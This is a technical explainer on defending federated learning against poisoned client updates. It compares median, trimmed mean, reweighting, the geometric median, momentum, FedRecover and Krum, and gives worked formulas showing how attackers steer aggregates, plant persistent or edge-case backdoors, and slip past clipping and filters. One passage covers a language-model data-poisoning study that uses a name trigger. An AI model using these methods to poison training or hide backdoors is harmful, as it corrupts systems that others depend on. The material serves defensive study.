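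The attacker can move the plain average as far as it likes, but it can only move the median between 0.08 and 0.12 and the trimmed mean between 0.067 and 0.133. The honest values set these limits, so the ranges are narrow when honest clients agree and wide when they don't. The attacker can shift the trimmed mean even when the server drops its value. If the attacker sends 9.00, the server drops 9.00 and the honest 0.00, and keeps the honest 0.20 that it would otherwise have dropped.

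Both rules need an honest majority, and the trimmed mean must drop at least as many values at each end as there are attackers. Under these conditions, Yin and colleagues calculate how much error can remain in the trained model. With m clients, n training examples per client and a malicious share α, the error under trimmed mean is at most about

α/√n + 1/√(nm),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The term 1/√(nm) reflects the limited amount of data and shrinks as more clients join. The term α/√n comes from the attackers, and more clients do not reduce it if the malicious share stays the same. With 100 examples per client and 10% of clients malicious, the attackers' term is 0.01. The data term falls from 0.01 with 100 clients to 0.001 with 10,000. The median has a further error term of 1/n.

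Yin and colleagues also show that no method, including filtering, can do better than this formula in the worst case, at least for strongly convex problems (roughly, those where the error forms a single bowl with one lowest point). Honest updates vary by chance, and a server that sees only the updates cannot reliably identify an attacker who stays within that variation. Some influence is therefore unavoidable with either defence, although it can be very small when every client has plenty of data.

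The analysis assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true in federated learning. It also assumes that the honest values for each parameter are reasonably well behaved, for instance not too skewed. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, because small shifts add up. Moving the median from 0.10 to 0.12 is a minor change to one parameter, but the same 0.02 shift in each of a million parameters has a combined length of 20.

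Without an attack, both rules discard useful information. Cao and colleagues measured the effect by training models with only honest clients. The table gives the share of test examples that each model got wrong.

| Task | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST, non-IID) | 4% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
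| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 16% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Activity from phone sensors | 3% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Tissue samples (CH-MNIST) | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |

The loss of accuracy varies a lot between tasks, from almost nothing on tissue samples to eight or nine percentage points on CIFAR-10. FLTrust stayed within two points of the plain average on every task. The median and trimmed mean are likely to do worst when only a few clients have examples of something the model needs to learn. If one client in five has examples of a rare dialect and sends +1.0 for a parameter that the others leave at 0, the plain average moves by 0.2, while the median and trimmed mean do not move.

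## What a down-weighted update can still do in one round

A server that gives a suspicious client a small weight, and takes no other precaution, hardly limits that client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in Lemma 1 of *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the paper that introduced Krum. The lemma is the strongest mathematical support for the argument that reweighting leaves some compromise behind, but it assumes that the attacker can send an update of any length. If the server also limits length, the attacker's remaining influence can be very small, though it is usually not zero.

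### Any fixed weight above zero

The lemma covers every server that combines updates as a weighted sum,

A = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + … + w_n u_n,

where A is the change that the server makes to the global model and the weights are fixed numbers other than zero. The lemma states that a single Byzantine client can make A equal any vector U it likes.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let client n be the attacker, and let H be the combined contribution of all the others, w_1 u_1 + … + w_(n−1) u_(n−1). The attacker sends

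u_n = (U − H) / w_n.

If the other clients' weighted updates sum to H, an attacker with weight w_n can make the aggregate equal any update U by sending (U − H)/w_n. The server multiplies this by w_n and adds H, which gives U. With equal weights of 1/n, this is the formula that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used to replace a whole model. If the server cuts the attacker's weight from 10% to 1%, the attacker can still get the same result by sending an update about ten times as large.

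Blanchard and colleagues add that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but that it would first need to detect which client is Byzantine. The lemma therefore supports giving the attacker zero weight, which is a narrower claim than supporting filtering in general. A filter that misses the attacker leaves it with a weight above zero, and if the filter doesn't check the update's length, the attacker can use the same formula.

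The formula contains H, so the attacker has to know what the honest clients will send. Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows this, as is standard for Byzantine clients, but a real attacker would usually have to guess. Any error in its guess of H makes the result miss U by the same amount, whatever the attacker's weight. Late in training, guessing zero may be good enough, as in the model-replacement attack.

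The weights also have to be fixed, so that the attacker can change its update without changing the update's weight. FLTrust doesn't meet this condition, because it rescales every update to the length of the server's own. A rule that bases weights only on direction meets it in part. The attacker can't reach every possible U, since a new direction may bring a different weight, but if a harmful direction gets a weight of 0.05, the attacker can push the model as far as it likes in that direction by sending a longer update.

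### Ten clients and a length limit

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. Nine are honest, and each sends an update of +1. The server flags the tenth as suspicious and cuts its weight to 0.01, which leaves 0.11 for each of the others. The honest clients contribute 9 × 0.11 = 0.99. To make the aggregate −1, the attacker solves 0.99 + 0.01u = −1 for its update u and sends −199.

If the server also clips updates to length 1, the honest updates stay the same, but the attacker's shrinks from −199 to −1. The attacker then contributes −0.01, and the aggregate is 0.98. If the server instead discarded the attacker's update and shared its weight among the other clients, the aggregate would be 1.00. Half of the 0.02 gap comes from the poisoned update, and the other half comes from the 1% of the weight that the honest clients would otherwise have had.

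The table repeats the calculation for other weights, with the honest clients sharing the rest equally.

| Attacker's weight | Update needed to reach −1 without clipping | Lowest aggregate with clipping to length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (equal weights) | −19 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | −199 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | −1,999 | 0.998 |
| 0 | Impossible | 1.00 |

Reweighting is much more useful when the server also clips the length of updates, because the attacker's influence then shrinks roughly in proportion to its weight. Without clipping, the attacker reaches −1 at any weight above zero.

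The general formula is short. If h is the weighted average of the honest updates alone and w is the attacker's weight, the aggregate is (1 − w)h + wu. This differs from h by w(u − h), so if the server clips the attacker's update to length M, the gap is at most

w(M + ‖h‖).

Lowering M reduces the gap only until it starts to shorten the honest updates too. With M = 0.5 in the ten-client example, the aggregate is 0.49 with the attacker and 0.50 without it, still a 2% difference.

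The 2% figure can also understate the attacker's effect, because here the honest clients push the same parameter in the opposite direction. In a larger model, the attacker can choose a parameter that honest updates barely change. Suppose the attacker has 1% of the weight and sends (0, 1), while the honest clients all send (1, 0). The aggregate is (0.99, 0.01), and the attacker alone determines the change in the second parameter.

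### The constant pull on a geometric median

Some servers reduce weights automatically when updates lie far from the rest. The geometric median works this way. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates,

Σ a_i ‖z − u_i‖,

where a_i is client i's starting weight. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) use it in place of the average in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. It has no simple formula, so the server finds it by repeated averaging. It starts with a guess for z, gives each client the weight

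b_i = a_i / ‖z − u_i‖,

and takes the weighted average of the updates as its next guess. (A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.) Three to five repetitions usually come close to the answer.

A client at twice the distance gets half the weight, so it might seem that a very distant attacker has almost no influence. But a client's pull on the average is its weight times its distance, and the distance cancels:

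b_i × ‖z − u_i‖ = a_i.

Every client therefore pulls z towards its own update with a constant force, however far away that update is. The geometric median is the point where these pulls balance.

For example, four honest clients send the updates (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which average to (0, 0), and an attacker sends (10, 0). The plain average of all five is (2, 0), while the geometric median is about (0.58, 0). At that point, the pulls from the first two honest clients cancel, and the other two each offset half of the attacker's pull.

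If the attacker sends (1000, 0) instead, the plain average moves to (200, 0). The geometric median stays exactly where it was, even though the attacker's share of its final weights falls from 2.2% to 0.02%. An attacker's influence on the median can therefore stay the same even when its weight becomes very small.

The attacker's influence depends on how much the honest clients disagree. If the four honest updates were twice as far from the centre, the attacker could shift the median twice as far. In the ten-client example, where all the honest clients send +1, the geometric median is exactly 1 whatever the attacker sends. Adding honest clients also reduces the attacker's influence. With one attacker and 25 honest clients at each of the four points above instead of one, the shift falls from 0.58 to 0.02.

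Pillutla and colleagues use a known result to limit the shift in general. Suppose corrupted updates hold a share θ of the starting weight, with θ below one half, and the farthest honest update lies at distance r from the honest average. The geometric median is then at most

2r(1 − θ) / (1 − 2θ)

from the honest average. The limit is about 2.7r when θ is 20%, but 51r when θ is 49%. It is a worst case, and the actual shift in the five-client example, where θ was 20%, was only 0.58r.

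The experiments also included the kind of attack in Lemma 1, in which corrupted clients chose their updates so that the average became the negative of what it would otherwise have been. Training with plain averaging diverged in almost every setting, while training with the geometric median still converged. The geometric median never set the corrupted clients' weights to zero, but bounding their influence was enough to keep the attack from wrecking the model.

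Pillutla and colleagues designed their method for secure aggregation, so each client has to calculate its own weight, b_i. A client that lies about its weight can again control the result. They rule out such clients by assuming that everyone follows the aggregation procedure honestly, even if their updates are poisoned.

### Rules whose influence returns to zero

In robust statistics, an influence function measures how much a tiny fraction of outliers at a given point moves an estimate. For the plain average, the influence grows without limit as the outliers move away. For the geometric median, it is bounded but doesn't fall back to zero. Statisticians also use "redescending" rules, where the influence returns to zero once an outlier is far enough away.

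The minimum covariance determinant is a related method for data with several dimensions, and estimates the centre from the most tightly clustered part of the data. According to *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017), distant outliers have no effect on its estimate of the centre when the data follow a normal distribution. They still have a constant influence on its estimates of the variances, so the method limits their influence there but does not remove it.

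Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply vanishing influence to federated learning in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. Their server starts with an estimate of the honest average and ignores every update farther from it than a threshold τ. It then moves the estimate towards the remaining updates and repeats. The table compares one update's pull under four rules, with τ = 2 and equal starting weights, leaving out the common factor 1/n.

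| Distance from the current estimate | Plain average | Centred clipping | Geometric median | Truncated quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues show that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics. They then calculate the error that distant attackers can cause under both. If a share δ of clients are malicious and all pull in the same direction, the aggregate misses the honest average by

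√(δ / (1 − 2δ)) × the honest spread,

where the honest spread is the typical distance of honest updates from their average. This result holds for moderate values of δ. With 20% of clients malicious, the error is 0.58 times the spread, the same as in the geometric-median example. It is zero if the honest clients agree perfectly or the attackers' pulls cancel out.

In one demonstration, ten honest clients sent updates scattered around (0, 0) and nine attackers sent updates near (10, 10). Centred clipping drifted towards the attackers even when it started at the true honest average. The truncated rule settled near the honest average, including when it started from the average of all 19 updates.

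This is an advantage over clipping only against attackers who send distant updates. As with a limit on length, an adaptive attacker who knows τ can stay just inside it, where both rules let the update through at full strength. In the table, an attacker at distance 2 has a pull of 2 under either rule. The truncated rule's guarantee also allows some remaining error. With 20% of clients malicious, the guaranteed limit on this error approaches one honest spread after many repetitions.

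### Small changes in parameters and behaviour

All these limits concern how far the parameters move. A small movement usually has little effect on most inputs, but it can still change the model's answer on a few.

Suppose a simple image classifier multiplies each of a photo's two features by a parameter, adds the results, and labels the photo "plane" if the total is above zero and "truck" otherwise. Its parameters are 1 and 0. An ordinary photo of a plane has features (0.5, 0) and scores 0.5. A photo of an unusual plane has features (0.05, −10) and scores 0.05, so the model labels both correctly. An attacker's update of length 1, weighted by 0.01, then raises the second parameter from 0 to 0.01. The ordinary photo still scores 0.5, so a test on ordinary photos would show no change, but the unusual one now scores 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 and is labelled "truck".

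*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) was an early challenge to the view that clipping and a little noise could stop backdoors. It introduced "edge-case" backdoors, which target natural but rare inputs. In one test, the attacker wanted an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Few honest clients are likely to have such photos, so honest clients' updates do little to correct the error.

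Their main theorem links these backdoors to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Suppose a change of size at most ε to each rare input would fool the model. The attacker looks for a change in one layer's parameters that has the same effect on the rare inputs without anyone altering them. This change also has to leave the layer's output exactly the same for the ordinary inputs. Both requirements are linear equations. If the inputs produce sufficiently distinct patterns of activity in that layer, the equations have a solution, and the shortest one has a length of at most

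ε√k / ρ,

where k is the number of rare inputs and ρ measures how distinct the patterns are. With ε = 0.1, k = 25 and ρ = 5, for example, a change of length 0.1 is enough. A model that small disturbances can fool may therefore need only a small parameter change to acquire a backdoor. The proof also explains the choice of rare inputs, because the required change becomes larger when the target inputs resemble ordinary ones.

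The theorem shows that a suitable change exists, but not that one client can get it through a given defence. It also requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the calculation, so the proof can't guarantee identical behaviour on millions of ordinary photos. A real attacker would have to use an approximate solution.

In experiments on images and tweet sentiment, attackers trained their models while keeping each update within a set length. When they chose the limit carefully, their backdoors got past clipping, the geometric median, Krum and weak noise. The attacks were repeated, so these results don't measure what a single update can do.

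They also seem to conflict with the earlier digit experiment, in which clipping largely stopped a backdoor. One likely reason is that Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, and training on those examples can undo the attack. When Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, their attack weakened but remained fairly effective.

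The server can't count on finding a leftover backdoor by inspecting the finished model either. The same paper proves that checking whether a neural network ever gives a wrong answer is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This is a worst-case result, so particular backdoors may still be easy to find.

A small parameter change can also have no effect on the model's answers. If the attacker in the toy classifier had moved the second parameter by only 0.004, the unusual plane's score would have fallen from 0.05 to 0.01, and the model would still have answered "plane". This may help explain why the backdoor in the earlier FLTrust test weakened by more than the attackers' weight did. Reweighting can therefore leave poison in the parameters and still prevent the backdoor from working.

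### Related evidence from training data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned training data rather than client updates, gives another reason to be careful about judging poison by its share of the total. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. When trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, reducing the poisoned share to under 5%, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Similarly, adding clean images to a digit classifier's training data raised its backdoor rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. The suggested explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether German goes with the name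 or with the number task, and the clean lists resolve this. The effect requires a trigger, enough poisoned examples and clean data that closely resemble them. Most earlier studies found that clean data weakened poison or made no difference. It also doesn't follow that lowering a client's weight would strengthen a backdoor, because the server applies the weight after the client has finished training. The finding is more relevant to the data that a malicious client chooses to train on. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues found that attackers did better with a mixture of clean and poisoned examples than with poisoned examples alone, but did not test whether the reason was the same.

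## How reduced poison builds up over many rounds

Clipping a poisoned update and giving it a small weight can make it almost harmless on its own. But training often runs for thousands of rounds, and an attacker may take part in many of them. Whether the remaining poison builds up into a working backdoor depends largely on how quickly updates from honest participants erase it.

### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration. Let b(t) be the strength of a backdoor after round t, starting from zero. In every round, the attacker pushes the model towards the backdoor by an amount s, the server multiplies that push by the attacker's weight w, and honest training erases a share r of the backdoor that was already there:

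b(t+1) = (1 − r) b(t) + w s

At first, the backdoor grows by almost w s per round. As it gets stronger, honest training erases more of it, until the loss of r b cancels the gain of w s. The backdoor therefore settles at

w s / r.

Suppose that s = 1 and that the backdoor becomes harmful above 0.15.

| Attacker's weight (w) | Share erased per round (r) | Level where it settles | First harmful round |
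| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0 | No limit | 16 |

With r = 0.05, cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 delays the harm by 26 rounds but doesn't prevent it. Halving the weight to 0.005 does prevent it, and so does doubling the rate of erasure. The backdoor stays harmless only if w is at most 0.15 r/s, which is 0.0075 when r = 0.05. If honest training erases nothing, any weight above zero eventually causes harm. In this model, a down-weighted attacker always leaves some of the backdoor in place, but the amount can stay below the harmful level forever.

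The model also assumes that the attacker takes part in every round. In the Gboard run described earlier, the average phone took part only about 2.3 times in 3,000 rounds, so an attacker would need to control many phones to do this. If an attacker with w = 0.01 and r = 0.05 takes part in only one round in ten, the backdoor never rises above about 0.025.

### Pushes that cancel and pushes that add up

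Poison accumulates only if the attacker keeps pushing in roughly the same direction. Suppose a defence limits an attacker to moving one parameter by 0.01 per round. After 1,000 rounds of pushing upwards, the attacker has moved the parameter by 10. If the attacker pushes up or down at random each round, the parameter typically ends up only about 0.3 from where it started.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that older untargeted attacks cancel out much of their own effect because they compute a new harmful update each round, which may raise a parameter that the next update lowers. The researchers trained a digit classifier with trimmed mean as the defence and measured the share of parameters whose malicious updates reversed direction from one round to the next. For the MPAF attack, the share stayed above 35% throughout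 training. For the Fang attack, it was about 10% for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, during which the model made many errors. It later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

In the PoisonedFL attack, every malicious client pushes the model in the same random direction, chosen at the start, for the whole of training. The attacker also adjusts the size of the push so that the server is less likely to reject it. A random direction is enough because a model that moves far enough in almost any random direction stops working. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the defence or the honest clients' data.

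Xie and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets against eight defences. They used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. Training lasted thousands of rounds, with a tenth of all clients taking part in each. The table shows the model's error rate on test examples from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Purchase, a set of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 types of customer. FLCert, the only new defence here, trains a separate model on each of ten groups of clients and has the models vote.

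| Defence | Digits, no attack | Digits, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 2.1% | 90.0% | 8.7% | 99.3% |
| Clipping | 2.3% | 90.3% | 8.3% | 70.7% |
| Median | 4.7% | 86.5% | 16.7% | 70.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 88.7% | 8.4% | 53.9% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 88.7% | 21.5% | 67.3% |
| FLCert | 3.3% | 88.1% | 18.3% | 43.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 75.3% | 11.1% | 73.6% |
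| FLAME | 2.9% | 88.6% | 12.3% | 28.1% |
| FLDetector | 4.7% | 90.0% | 16.7% | 99.4% |

Random guessing among ten digits gives an error rate of 90%, so most of these digit classifiers were close to useless. The best of the seven older attacks raised the digit error rate to only 11.3% against trimmed mean, although several of the seven had access to every honest client's updates.

The clipping result is the clearest evidence that the effects of limited poisoned updates can add up. The server shortened every update to the average honest length, so no single round could do much damage, yet the final error rate was 90.3%. However, the fake clients sent about 17% of the updates, so their combined influence was far stronger than that of a lone attacker with a weight of 1%, and the experiment doesn't show that such a weak attacker would succeed.

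FLTrust failed for a different reason. On Purchase, the average fake client had a weight of 0.008, while the average honest client had 0.007. The trust scores did not reduce the attackers' influence at all, so this result is weak evidence of what attackers can do with a small weight.

The last three defences in the table exclude clients or updates. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the most central updates, let through 32% of the malicious updates on Purchase. FLAME let through 44% but had a much lower error rate, probably because it also clips updates and adds noise. FLDetector classified all the fake clients as honest.

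Filtering had an advantage when there were fewer attackers. With only 5% as many fake clients as honest ones, PoisonedFL still broke every defence on the CIFAR-10 images except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

PoisonedFL sabotages training rather than hiding something in the model. The same principle probably also applies to backdoors, because an attacker who wants the same hidden behaviour in every round has a reason to keep pushing the model in similar directions.

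### How long a backdoor lasts

The toy model treats r as a fixed property of honest training, but in practice the attacker can influence it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains that an ordinary backdoor fades because honest clients keep changing the parameters it depends on. Honest training makes most of its changes to a small share of the parameters, so a backdoor that relies on the others lasts longer.

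*Neurotoxin* measures a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves during which backdoor accuracy stays above 50%. *BackFed* uses the same threshold. In a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, the accuracy of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. The Neurotoxin attack's backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The server clipped updates throughout, so clipping didn't stop either attack from planting its backdoor.

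If backdoor accuracy started near 100% and shrank in proportion to b, these lifespans would correspond to r of about 6% and 1%. The largest weight that keeps the toy backdoor harmless would then fall from about 0.9% to 0.15%. The comparison is rough because steady decay would have left the ordinary backdoor at about 22% accuracy after 24 rounds, but it had disappeared by then.

Several newer backdoors last much longer:

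- In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), backdoors planted by a persistent attacker still had more than 50% accuracy after 600 rounds in half of the scenarios. In only two cases did accuracy fall below 35%.
- In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked during a window of 100 rounds, and backdoor accuracy then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. The attack makes triggered inputs resemble the target class inside the model, so honest training has less reason to undo it.
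- In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients left after 400 rounds. Their backdoor stayed stable for over 1,000 more, while one made with Neurotoxin gradually declined.

The choice of threshold also greatly affects a backdoor's measured lifespan. *STAIN-FL* (2026) counts the rounds after an attack in which backdoor accuracy is above each of several thresholds. Across its configurations, accuracy was at least 50% in only 1 to 10 rounds, but at least 25% in 272 to 387. These backdoors had almost no lifespan by the usual definition, but an attacker who could try the trigger repeatedly might have found them useful for hundreds of rounds, unless a clean model scores nearly as high.

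These experiments tracked backdoors that models had already learned, so they don't show that the weaker effect of a down-weighted update would last as long. But they suggest that it is risky for a server to assume that honest training will remove whatever poison its defence lets through.

### Why the server needs a memory

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that attackers can exploit any defence that treats each round separately. A small push hidden within the random variation of honest updates looks like noise in a single round, but it builds up over many rounds as the real noise averages out.

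Their theorem covers every rule whose result would stay the same if the server mixed up the clients' names in each round. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum all have this property, because they ignore who sent what in the past. Suppose a share δ of clients are malicious and honest updates have variance σ². For any such rule, and given enough clients, there is a training problem on which the error remains at least about

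δσ² / μ,

leaving out a constant. Here μ measures how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best parameters.

The toy model helps to explain this formula. Take a model with one parameter x, whose best value is 0 and whose error is μx²/2. In each round, honest training with step size η pulls x back towards zero, and the attackers add a constant push p:

x(t+1) = (1 − ημ) x(t) + η p

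This has the same form as the backdoor equation, with r = ημ. The parameter settles at p/μ, where the error is p²/(2μ). The attackers can hide a push of about σ√δ, which gives an error of δσ²/(2μ). With σ = 1 and 10% of clients malicious (δ = 0.1), the error is 0.1 when μ = 0.5 and 1 when μ = 0.05. When μ is smaller, the problem is flatter and the model is pulled back more weakly, so the same hidden push causes a larger error.

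The theorem applies to Krum even though Krum discards almost every update. A filter that keeps no information from earlier rounds therefore has the same weakness as the median.

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum. Instead of its latest update, each honest client sends a running average,

m_new = (1 − β) × latest update + β × m_old.

With β = 0.9, each client's running average covers roughly its last ten updates, which reduces the variance of the honest ones to about a tenth. If an honest update typically varied by 1 before, it now varies by about 0.3. An attacker's steady push of 0.5 was well within the noise before averaging, but is now larger than the typical honest variation. Malicious clients can ignore the instruction to average and send anything, but they have much less honest variation to hide in. The server then uses centred clipping to combine the running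 averages, so it still doesn't exclude anyone.

Under this scheme, the guaranteed limit on the remaining error shrinks towards zero as training continues. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that influence reduction must leave lasting damage. However, the guarantee requires all clients to draw their data from the same distribution, and the proof for centred clipping allows at most 10% of clients to be malicious. The guarantee also concerns how well the model learns its main task, not backdoors, which Karimireddy and colleagues treat as a separate, open problem.

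In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved all five rules tested. Centred clipping with momentum nearly matched the accuracy of training without an attack, even against two attacks that make small, hidden pushes over many rounds. In one of these tests, 11 of the 25 clients were malicious, far more than the proof covers.

The same clients also have to stay malicious throughout. If the attacker could control a different group in each round, the lower limit on the error would apply to every rule, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering clients in advance to stop attackers from changing identity, but a phone that takes part only two or three times still has almost no history to average.

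PoisonedFL shows that storing clients' past updates does not help if the server looks for the wrong pattern in them. FLDetector kept a record of each client's updates but still missed every fake client, because it treated consistency as a sign of honesty. Xie and colleagues then designed a detector that looked for suspiciously consistent clients, which worked until they adapted the attack to vary its updates slightly. They did not test momentum with centred clipping.

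### Attackers who can keep trying

Rieger and colleagues object that a server which never identifies its attackers has to stop them every time. This objection becomes stronger as the number of rounds grows. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. A server that bans the attacker after the first few attempts avoids most of that risk.

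But one success doesn't always matter. If the backdoor fades after 11 rounds, the attacker has to succeed repeatedly, whereas one success could be enough if it lasts for 900. In experiments by Rieger and colleagues, their own filter, CrowdGuard, failed harmlessly when training began from a random model. It accepted every poisoned update in the first round, but the model was changing so much at that stage that backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%, and the filter caught the attackers from the next round onwards.

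Banning clients also risks removing honest ones. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of honest clients in each round and bans them permanently, an honest client that takes part in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of being banned. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal a high-risk decision for a similar reason. A server could wait for several flags before banning a client, but this gives attackers more time to poison the model.

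Some influence-reduction methods, such as FoolsGold and Palit's method, keep a record of each client across rounds. A client whose trust score has stayed near zero for fifty rounds is an obvious candidate for a ban. The objection is strongest against clipping, noise and the median, which keep no record of individual clients.

### Undoing poison after the server has admitted it

A server may correctly identify attackers only after the model already contains a backdoor, because detection methods often need many updates to identify them confidently. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, point out that the server can't simply go back to an earlier version of the model, because it doesn't know when the attack began. It could train a new model without the detected attackers, but all the remaining clients would have to repeat their work.

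When Cao, Jia and colleagues replayed the old honest updates without the malicious ones, the resulting models did little better than guessing. The honest clients had calculated their updates for the poisoned model, so those updates no longer fit once the server removed the attackers and the model developed differently.

FedRecover corrects the old updates for this difference. The server stores every global model and every client's update during the original training. After it detects the attackers, it starts a new model and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

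estimated update = old update + H × (new model − old model)

H describes how a client's update changes when the model changes. Calculating it exactly would take too much computation, so the server approximates it from earlier differences between the two training runs. Small errors can build up, so the server also asks clients for real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It asks for another whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires real updates about 11% of the time.

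In one test, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in a digit classifier trained with trimmed mean. The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs. FedRecover reduced this to 1%, the same as training from scratch, with 88% less work for the clients. Both methods had a 7% error rate on ordinary digits.

In tests with an untargeted attack, FedRecover was nearly always as accurate as training from scratch, even when the server missed up to half of the malicious clients. It was less accurate only when the server used plain averaging and missed at least 40% of them. But this is a lenient comparison, because the undetected attackers also take part in training from scratch.

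FedRecover needs a complete record of individual updates, so it can't work with secure aggregation. A run the size of the Gboard example would require storing 19.5 million updates. Cao, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that someone who broke into the server after training could use the record to learn about clients. A server with its own clean data could instead continue training the poisoned model on that data. In their digit experiments, matching FedRecover this way took about 1,000 clean examples, and the approach worked much less well when the examples differed from the clients' data.

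*Gradient Purification* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with later removal. The method is for decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange updates directly with their neighbours, without a central server. Each honest client gradually lowers the weight of a neighbour whose contributions keep differing from its own, and keeps a running total of what it has accepted from each neighbour. When a neighbour's weight falls to a tenth of its normal value, the client cancels that neighbour's entire total at once.

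This cancellation removes the neighbour's contributions from the running estimate that guides later training. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so they still contain some of the poison as well as anything useful the neighbour taught it. Li and colleagues rely on further honest training to remove the poison and expect the useful part to survive.

They tested this with five clients and the MNIST digits. Four honest clients held the digits 2 to 9. The malicious fifth client held all the 0s and 1s. It used the 0s to plant a backdoor and left the 1s clean.

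| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Accuracy on the digit 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Four other defences | 26.7% to 34.7% | 0% to 4.8% |
| Gradient purification | 8.3% | 28.4% |
| Malicious client excluded from the start | 5.1% | 0% |

Gradient purification left slightly more of the backdoor than complete exclusion did, but the model learned to recognise some 1s, even though no honest client had examples of them. This is an extreme case, and keeping any poison would be hard to justify if honest clients had examples of every digit.

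The method also depends entirely on detecting the malicious neighbour. In a separate test, the model reached about 91% accuracy with either of two detection rules. Without detection, its accuracy was 10.09%, the same as with no defence.

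## How filtering works

Like gradient purification, a filter depends on detection, but it has to judge the updates in every round, before the server combines them.

In most filters, the server calculates a signal from each update, such as its length or direction, and compares the signals with one another or with a trusted reference. It then discards the updates that look suspicious and averages the rest. Suppose five clients send updates of length 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0, and the server rejects any update longer than twice the median. The median is 1.1, so the server discards the last update and gives each of the others a weight of 1/4. An attacker can easily get past this filter by sending a shorter update, so most filters use signals that are harder to imitate.

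### Distance between updates

Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together. Blanchard and colleagues show that two attackers can defeat the obvious rule of keeping the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One attacker sends an extreme update, which drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends exactly that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server keeps it.

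Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. If the server has n updates and expects f of them to be malicious, each update's score is

s(i) = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to u_i,

and the server keeps the update with the lowest score. Take seven clients, two of them malicious, so that each score uses the three nearest updates. The honest updates average 1.0. The attackers send 6 and 31, which makes the average of all seven exactly 6.

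| Update | Sender | Krum score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Honest | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | Honest | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | Honest | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | Honest | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | Honest | 0.45 |
| 6 | Malicious | 69.2 |
| 31 | Malicious | 2,389.2 |

The simpler rule would keep 6, while Krum keeps 1.2.

Each score counts only the n − f − 2 nearest updates, which leaves out the f + 1 farthest. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest. Any poisoned update that counts towards an honest client's score is therefore at least as close as an honest update that was left out. This stops attackers from inflating honest scores with extreme updates. A poisoned update can still be selected, but only if its score is at least as low as every honest one, which keeps it fairly close to the honest group.

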